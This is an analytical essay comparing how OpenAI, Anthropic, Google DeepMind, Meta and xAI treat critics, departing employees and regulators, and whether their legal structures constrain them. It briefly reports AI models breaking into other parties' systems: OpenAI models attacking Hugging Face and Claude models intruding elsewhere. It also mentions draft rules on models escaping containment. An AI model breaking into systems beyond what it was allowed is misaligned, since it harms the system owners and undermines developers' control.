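OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. They weren't allowed to tell anyone that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, risked losing equity they had already earned, which was often worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and thought he was giving up most of his family's wealth.

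These terms weakened one of the ways a mission is supposed to bind a company. Staff who join for the mission can warn the public when the company departs from it, and former staff are normally freest to do so. Under OpenAI's terms, a former employee with $2 million in equity had to be willing to lose it to give such a warning. Critics and regulators would have heard less as a result, and wouldn't have known why.

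Altman apologised within about a day of Piper's first article. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that he hadn't known the provision existed, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents containing the relevant powers, including some that Altman had signed in April 2023. His signature made him responsible for the terms, but it doesn't prove that he was lying, because a chief executive can sign a long document without taking in every clause.

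Jason Kwon told staff that the company had noticed the problem about a month before the article. If so, someone at OpenAI had recognised that the terms were wrong before the press reported on them, but former employees remained bound by them. Less than a week after the first article, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and was releasing them from the promise, unless the promise was mutual. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

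OpenAI gave up real protection against criticism, so the withdrawal meets part of the test for a constraint. Public exposure is a more convincing explanation than the mission, because the mission was the same before and after the article. The mission may have made the exposure more damaging, since a company that recruits people to benefit humanity looks especially bad when it pays them to keep quiet. But threatening to cancel equity employees have already earned would anger them almost anywhere, and nearly everyone at OpenAI had equity to lose.

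In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal officials, and to give up any whistleblower reward. An SEC rule forbids companies from hindering reports of possible securities violations, even through a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. These allegations concerned regulators directly, while the earlier reports had mostly been about public criticism.

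Senators questioned OpenAI that same month. OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers required them to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, the senators asked whether OpenAI did the same.

Kokotajlo went on to criticise OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047, a California safety bill. In August 2024 he and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's author, saying that OpenAI's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith" (Fortune (2024)). In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), sent to the governor and legislative leaders, they explained that they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe. The exit terms would have discouraged this kind of criticism, although Kokotajlo had never agreed to them.

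### Achiam's criticism of the subpoenas

Joshua Achiam criticised OpenAI's subpoenas in October 2025 while he still worked there, in a job promoting its mission, so he had more to lose than a former employee. Writing in a personal capacity, he accepted part of management's case, that Musk was "certainly out to get us". But he argued that OpenAI could fight Musk over what was already public, and that there were many ways to engage productively with a bill like SB 53, Goldman reports.

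OpenAI stood by the subpoenas. Achiam's statement came too late to affect what the company collected from Encode. It might have made OpenAI's lawyers more cautious the next time, but outsiders would struggle to tell.

In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had broken up Achiam's team, which Altman had announced in September 2024, and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist". According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company and said the team's members were doing similar work in their new roles. It was unclear whether Achiam would lead a team again.

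The timing alone proves little about whether OpenAI broke up the team as punishment, because reorganising safety teams was common at the company. A critic could easily see it as punishment, since the team had existed for about 16 months and disappeared four months after its leader rebuked management in public. But OpenAI had also broken up its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024, in each case just after the team's leaders left.

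Achiam's later conduct doesn't suggest a bitter quarrel. In May 2026 he was among the witnesses who disputed Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety. He testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" during an argument about AI safety at a company meeting (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). He left in July after nearly nine years. He told staff that no single incident was behind his decision and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs (AInauten, 2026, *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company*, summarising a Wired report).

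Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced his departure within days of Achiam's. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. Gizmodo mocked the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for a less generous explanation of Heidecke's exit, and there is none for Achiam's either.

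To its credit, OpenAI tolerated dissent from its head of mission alignment. A company that treated every objection as disloyalty could easily have dismissed him. But tolerating a critic is much easier than acting on the criticism. He could say that a legal demand conflicted with the mission, but he had no evident power to stop one.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack. METR published a detailed report in late August. Wang, a program manager, had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

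OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of clear policy violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a public statement of 9 October in which OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the specific violations.

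Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the accusations one by one in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies that advise on safety and the mission.

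| Subject | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|
| A leak to The Information about a model design that might be harder to monitor | None of them was the source, and the article harmed their own work |
| Korbak's contact with METR | He tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation |
| Balesni's contact with other companies | He consulted his managers, board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
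| Wang's access to an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| A rumour about a shared board-level memo | Nobody had raised it with them, and they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption |

The two accounts could describe the same conduct, since Korbak could have broken an information policy while talking to METR. In that case, it matters whether the policy was clear at the time and whether OpenAI enforced it equally. The researchers say that the rules were still changing and that they acted within the "norms" of the time, but they could still have broken a written rule that people had often ignored. Wang's explanation doesn't involve METR, so contact with the evaluator can't easily account for all three dismissals.

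OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details. Employers often avoid publishing accusations against named people, and the evidence might contain confidential information. Investigating a cyberattack also involves material that could help other attackers. But because OpenAI won't be specific, outsiders can't check its explanation, and employees can't tell which contacts with an evaluator are safe. The researchers asked OpenAI to write clear rules for such work, a sensible request even if all three dismissals were justified.

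OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He had also sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Balesni's account closely resembles Aschenbrenner's, which suggests that safety researchers and OpenAI's managers have disagreed for years about what employees may share with outside experts.

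The law seems to give employees little protection when they contact an evaluator such as METR. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with them, but METR is none of these. An employee may therefore be safer taking the same facts to a regulator than to an evaluator the company invited in.

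It made sense to send the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, because the committee can halt a model's release. It could ask whether OpenAI still had enough qualified people to test a model safely, or insist on outside evaluation before a release. But the California agreement doesn't give it the power to reverse a dismissal.

The letter also pressed OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI does, the fear that it was using the dismissals to keep evaluators out will seem less justified, but if METR's access shrinks, Korbak's account will seem more credible.

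### Mission, publicity and employees' money

All four disputes attracted a lot of publicity, but OpenAI gave way in only two, so publicity alone can't explain the outcomes. In those two, employees also had a strong financial interest in the result. In 2023 they stood to lose a great deal if the company collapsed, and in 2024 the exit terms threatened equity they already owned. In the disputes over the subpoenas and the 2026 dismissals, few other employees had money at risk, and OpenAI held its position.

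This pattern fits the view that profit prevails, with employees profiting as well as investors. But four cases are too few to establish it, and employees have sometimes supported causes that could cost them money. In 2026, 394 employees signed a petition asking for ways to slow frontier AI development if necessary. Several senior executives signed too. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints OpenAI's response, which was friendly and appealed to the mission. But OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", so agreeing with the petition did not require it to give up anything immediately.

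The mission did affect how people argued. Achiam and the three researchers appealed to it, as did both the directors in 2023 and the employees who opposed them. It gave objectors a standard that management had publicly accepted, which employees of an ordinary company might lack. But it didn't settle who was right. In 2026 the researchers urged their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission", while OpenAI said it couldn't do its work without trust.

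These cases probably make objecting internally look less effective than it is, because objections that succeed quietly leave no public record. An engineer who persuades a manager to delay a release has no reason to write an open letter. The public learned of the delays that Zico Kolter's committee requested only because he had to testify under oath in Musk's lawsuit. The record also omits failed objections by employees who quietly gave up, or who signed the old exit agreements and kept their promise. OpenAI could make quiet successes and failures easier to count by publishing how many safety objections employees raised each year, how many changed a decision, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later.

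## Anthropic and other developers compared

Among the best-known Western AI developers, nonprofit control is not associated with better treatment of critics and regulators. OpenAI is the only one controlled by a charity, yet Anthropic has mostly treated both groups better. Meta and xAI, which have no binding mission, have on some measures treated them worse than OpenAI has. A mission may therefore matter even if control by a charity doesn't, but the companies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that.

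### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing its shares, says that as a public benefit corporation (PBC) the company must balance profit against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls this duty "a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation". But OpenAI's business is also a PBC, and its directors must disregard financial interests entirely on safety and security issues. The companies differ more in who chooses their directors than in these duties.

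Anthropic has five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
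| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose. On a board of seven, the Trust therefore chooses four directors and the founders in effect choose three.

The founders' votes far exceed their ownership. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. At that ratio, each founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, and the seven together own about 10%. Each stake was worth roughly $25 billion at the company's value on its first day of trading, and the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

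The seven founders must act together to use their special share. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

The Trust has five seats, one of them vacant in October 2026. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). It had more AI safety expertise when Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of its first five trustees.

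### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment when it announced the details in 2023, and it wanted a way to undo mistakes. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain the original rules, which they had helped to draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. There were three ways to change the Trust's powers:

- the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change
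- the trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board
- a large enough majority of stockholders could impose one without the trustees' consent

The majority needed for the third route was to rise as the Trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked developers' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Shortly before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation allowed the Trust's stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent, so any power to overrule the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

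The listing changed who could overrule the Trust. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now do so if the employees join them. Public investors can't do so alone, at least if the vote depends on general voting power, because the founders hold more than half of it. Fried and Reiter's case for Anthropic's design relied on investors holding a "kill switch", so it is weaker if Mowshowitz is right that insiders now hold it.

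Anthropic's employees could oppose the Trust through a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023. Class E stock pays Anthropic's employees nothing, but many of them presumably own other shares, so they have the same financial reasons to resist a costly decision as OpenAI's employees did.

The Trust can also lose influence through vacancies. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that its appointees first made up a majority of the board on 14 April 2026. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties. The founders didn't take the majority away, and the trustees could have restored it by appointing a replacement.

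The balance should eventually move toward the Trust, whose stock has no expiry date. Once the founders' special share disappears, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so nobody can replace all the directors at once (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report).

### Protection for the mission or for the founders

Anthropic's argument for the Trust begins with people who have no contract with the company, such as members of the public who might die in an AI-assisted attack. Unlike customers and suppliers, they can't negotiate with Anthropic. The PBC form lets directors consider the public's interests, but Anthropic argued in 2023 that this wasn't enough while only stockholders could elect, remove or sue directors, and that directors also needed to answer to somebody with no financial stake in the company.

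The founders' share adds protection against the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales worried about, because a bidder could win over every public shareholder at Anthropic and still lose the vote. The share also lets the founders give away most of their wealth without giving up control, so they can't cite the need to keep their votes as a reason not to donate. Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

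All this protects well against investors, but much less well against the founders. The company chose the first trustees. Sitting trustees choose their successors, but must first consult the directors and chief executive, and each trustee serves for only a year at a time. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The company may withhold some information from them, for instance to protect customers' secrets. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so its nominating committee need not be independent, and it has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

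Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Morley and colleagues explain that the company itself, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, can sue to enforce the Trust's purpose. But the Trust is supposed to balance their interests against the public's. Anthropic isn't a charity, so an attorney general can't sue it for misusing charitable assets or make it sign an agreement like OpenAI's with California.

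Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can replace directors but, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they can't halt a model's release. Frazier has seen no explicit rule requiring even the board to approve a dangerous release. A critic who wanted someone independent to stop a company's unfair letter about a safety bill would get little help from either company's documents, and probably less from Anthropic's.

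The theory that independent enforcement matters most therefore predicts that Anthropic will behave no better than OpenAI. Anthropic has behaved better on the whole, though its record became more mixed in 2026.

### Anthropic's record on AI laws

Anthropic first offered to support SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, only if the legislature weakened it by dropping a planned state agency and preventing the attorney general from suing developers over poor safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Legislators accepted much of this. On 21 August 2024, the day OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill, Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. Anthropic stopped short of endorsing the bill, but was more supportive than OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all opposed it.

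Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, days before the legislature passed it. Amodei has since written that Anthropic played a key role in the law and argued for a stronger version, at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular. A sceptic could reply that SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to publish documents it was already publishing. Both accounts can be true, and because the law imposed such a light burden, the comparison reflects badly on OpenAI, which tried to obtain an exemption, more than it reflects well on Anthropic.

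Anthropic was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, answered that it didn't apply to those companies. That month, Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws.

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. The federal government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping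 its developer's control.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to ban a model that officials believed could help someone build a biological weapon. The court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have had to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that it didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. He thinks the bill arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than before, partly because it barred state courts and legislatures from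 suspending a model over such risks.

Hashim also credits the draft with good rules on security and on models that escape containment. The draft also gave federal officials a way to block a release, which OpenAI's June 2026 plan did not. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" and said it had argued for them openly since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

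The company's interests explain the draft fairly well. By then the federal government had punished Anthropic over its military contract, and a company in that position would want a judge to be able to check hostile officials. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. A more sympathetic reading is that an administration willing to punish one developer for political reasons might misuse a general power to block models, which would also be bad for safety.

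Anthropic has spent company money on elections, while OpenAI told its staff it would not give company money to super PACs. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future, the committee that OpenAI's president helped to fund. Anthropic spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, roughly the same as OpenAI. The two companies therefore differ much more in the policies they have sought than in how much they spend on lobbying. Critics in the Trump administration regard Anthropic's support for regulation as self-interested. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to get regulation that would protect it from competitors.

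### Anthropic's critics and former employees

Calvin has criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they responded very differently. OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 and defended the subpoena. In October 2026, he published a list of complaints about Anthropic. Amodei replied at length, saying that he was "a fan of the investigative work" Calvin had done and that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost daily. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange.

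The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because Encode had filed a brief against OpenAI in a lawsuit that threatened OpenAI's existence and had done nothing like that to Anthropic. A polite reply is also easy to give. But Amodei did concede specific mistakes, which Jason Kwon had not done when he defended OpenAI's subpoenas.

After Claude models broke into other people's systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration, not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have better handled the letter, the draft bill and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Making an accident sound less worrying than it was could mislead legislators deciding whether to change the law, so the letter outweighs the credit Anthropic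 deserves for its tone toward critics.

Anthropic had exit agreements similar to OpenAI's. It routinely included promises not to criticise the company in severance agreements, and some were unclear about whether the person could reveal that the promise existed. In July 2024, after former employees and others raised this online, co-founder Sam McCandlish said Anthropic had been removing the terms since June and wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, and that their routine use conflicted with its mission.

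Anthropic's terms were much milder than OpenAI's, because a former employee who spoke up didn't risk losing shares already earned. But Anthropic began removing them only after the scandal at OpenAI in May 2024. McCandlish's appeal to the mission may have been sincere, but fear of similar publicity would have been enough on its own to prompt the change.

### The change to Anthropic's safety policy

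In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. This was an unusually clear promise to give up money for safety. Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in the policy's third version, published in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors kept advancing quickly.

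That argument has some merit. If Anthropic paused for six months and less careful companies took its customers, the world might not be any safer. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise, and people had relied on that promise in judging the company. A commitment doesn't constrain a developer much if the developer drops it when keeping it would mean losing customers.

Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Keeping the fuller promises outside the framework published under SB 53 presumably makes them harder for California to enforce. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

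He also listed decisions that he said had cost Anthropic a lot commercially, including adopting strict biological safeguards, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced some of them. A company worried about its reputation or legal liability might have made several of the same choices.

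Anthropic weakened its pause commitment two months before the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board, and it circulated the draft bill some months after the majority formed. The Trust probably caused neither, but there is no public evidence that it objected to either or that its growing power improved the company's conduct.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice in February 2026, when it refused to drop two limits from a military contract worth up to $200 million. The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors.

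OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they looked like punishment for the company's public position. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic still listed the dispute among the risks it described to investors in October.

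Losing a $200 million contract would not have hurt Anthropic badly, but its executives told the court that the wider measures could cost it billions. Anthropic could have avoided those measures by agreeing to the Pentagon's wording. Goodwill from customers and staff offset some of the loss, though the company could hardly have counted on that in advance. Its refusal is better evidence that a mission restrained a developer than anything in OpenAI's dealings with officials, but Amodei and his colleagues made the decision, and nobody has shown that the Trust or the PBC's legal duties had any part in it.

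The episode also does not easily fit the idea of "mild" conduct toward government, because Anthropic defied a department and took it to court, which few companies of its size would risk. Many people who criticise OpenAI for fighting regulators admired Anthropic for this. A mission can make a company more combative, which may be good or bad depending on what the company is fighting for.

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its positions may bring more "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). It also warns that the government's actions and attitudes toward the company could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list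 almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over one they left out. Anthropic had already faced this one, so its warning is more informative than most. The warning also notifies shareholders that Anthropic may keep taking positions that lose money, which should make it harder for them to complain later.

### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's founders wanted some of the independence that OpenAI later gave its charity. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named. The founders then negotiated for years for a separate legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused, and The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had told its staff that year that the talks were over. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind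 with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary company with no duty to a separate mission.

Google opposed SB 1047, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to support a national law that would override state rules on frontier models. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, though with public reservations. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report and published one weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international promise about transparency, which Google denied.

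In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, left after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google's treatment of her seems no milder than OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers. But Google isn't known to have subpoenaed nonprofits that campaigned against it over AI safety.

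### Meta

Meta has no public mission that binds its directors, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes. The founders' stake in Anthropic gives them a similar kind of power, but over fewer directors.

Meta opposed SB 1047 partly because it releases models that anyone can download and modify, and feared liability for what others did with them. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, arguing that the code went beyond the law and created legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, mostly for its other businesses, which was roughly nine times OpenAI's figure. By early 2026 it was reportedly preparing to spend $65 million on state elections through committees that favour politicians friendly to the AI industry.

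Meta has enforced terms against a former employee that resemble those OpenAI put in its exit agreements and later withdrew. In March 2025 Meta obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive, from promoting her critical memoir. Meta called the book false and out of date, and relied on her promise, made when she left in 2017, not to criticise the company.

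### xAI

xAI is the only one of these developers to have had a public-benefit duty and given it up. Elon Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, and by May 2024 it had ended that status. CNBC revealed the change more than a year later. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission when xAI dropped its own.

xAI has gone to court against state AI laws. In December 2025 it sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it forced xAI to reveal trade secrets and violated its free speech. A judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. In April xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. The other four developers don't appear to have brought such a suit in their own names, though Google and Meta belong to a trade group, NetChoice,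 that often sues states over technology laws.

Musk's companies have also treated nonprofit critics more harshly than OpenAI has. In July 2023 X, the social network that later merged with xAI, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published research on hateful posts there. The judge who dismissed the case wrote that it was about punishing the group for its speech. OpenAI demanded documents from Encode but never sued it for damages.

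Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024, three months after xAI gave up its benefit status, while OpenAI, which a charity controlled, opposed the bill. X sued its critics while xAI still had its benefit status. Musk's treatment of critics and regulators did not improve or worsen when xAI's legal form changed, and his own views and grudges seem to predict it better.

### Structure and conduct side by side

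| Developer | Structure | Safety rules | Election money | Critics and dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC; a charity appoints all directors | Opposed SB 1047; sought a way around SB 53; asked for stricter rules in 2026 | None to super PACs from the company; $50 million from its president and his wife | Subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits; threatened vested equity until 2024 |
| Anthropic | PBC; the Trust elects most directors; founders hold 50.1% of the general vote | Gave amended SB 1047 qualified support; endorsed SB 53; drafted a federal bill to override it | $20 million to a group favouring safeguards | Answered Calvin publicly; restricted criticism in severance agreements until 2024 |
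| Google DeepMind | Part of Google; failed to win independence | Opposed SB 1047; signed the EU code | No AI super PAC of its own is known | Disputed departure of an AI ethics leader |
| Meta | Ordinary company controlled by its founder | Opposed SB 1047; refused the EU code | $65 million reportedly planned for state races | Enforced a former executive's promise not to criticise it |
| xAI | Gave up its benefit status by May 2024 | Musk backed SB 1047; sued California and Colorado; signed only the safety chapter of the EU code | Very large gifts by Musk, mostly not about AI | X sued a nonprofit that had criticised it |

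*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' written safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, so OpenAI did not lead on this measure either. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Anthropic was also the only developer to describe a senior risk officer's role in detail.

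The scores measure promises, not whether developers keep them, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision. Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors. If each company may relax its standards when a rival does, all of them can end up with lower standards, regardless of their missions.

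### Whether nonprofit control goes with milder conduct

The table doesn't support the claim that nonprofit control makes a developer milder toward critics and regulators. Anthropic has a better record than OpenAI on SB 1047, SB 53, exit agreements and nonprofit critics. OpenAI has a better record than Meta on the EU code and a better record than xAI on lawsuits against states. Google's and OpenAI's records are so close that their order depends on how much weight one gives the subpoenas.

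Even a ranking that matched the companies' structures perfectly would have been weak evidence. If structure made no difference and the five companies' conduct were ranked at random, OpenAI would come out mildest one time in five, and the two developers with binding missions would take the top two places one time in ten. Researchers would not normally accept either result as a finding, and the actual ranking matches the companies' structures less closely.

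The companies aren't independent cases. Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), although those shares carry almost no votes. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which Musk co-founded and later sued. The companies also copy each other and react to the same scandals, as Anthropic did when it removed its severance terms.

The developers' circumstances differ in ways that directly affect their conduct. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may pay more for a supplier with a reputation for caution. OpenAI's huge consumer product draws more complaints about children and privacy. Meta had a particular objection to SB 1047 because the company gave its models away. Only OpenAI faced a lawsuit like Musk's, which led to the subpoenas. Nobody knows what Anthropic would do if nonprofits filed briefs supporting an opponent trying to break it up.

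A further problem is that, at each developer, the people who chose the structure also made the decisions that the structure is supposed to explain. People who left OpenAI to put safety first, as the Amodeis did, would be likely both to create something like the Trust and to support SB 53, so the Trust may have had no effect on their support. Similarly, Google's managers wanted to keep control of DeepMind, and Musk was willing to drop xAI's public-benefit duty.

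Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these difficulties, because its founders and products stay largely the same. This comparison doesn't suggest that legal structure explains the behaviour either. OpenAI served its subpoenas while older agreements still required it to put the mission first in everything, and it asked for stricter laws after the recapitalization had narrowed that duty. Anthropic kept its public purpose throughout and gave its Trust more power, yet it dropped its promise to pause and drafted a bill that its usual allies opposed. Competition, political pressure and the views of a few executives changed over the same years, and any of them could explain more of the difference than the wording of a charter.

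The structures might still matter later. While founders who believe in a mission are in charge, their own judgement mostly agrees with it, so the legal form has little effect. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic may face a harder test when most of its founders have left and the trustees have to choose directors who will say no to managers they have no history with.

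## Statistical studies and experiments from other industries

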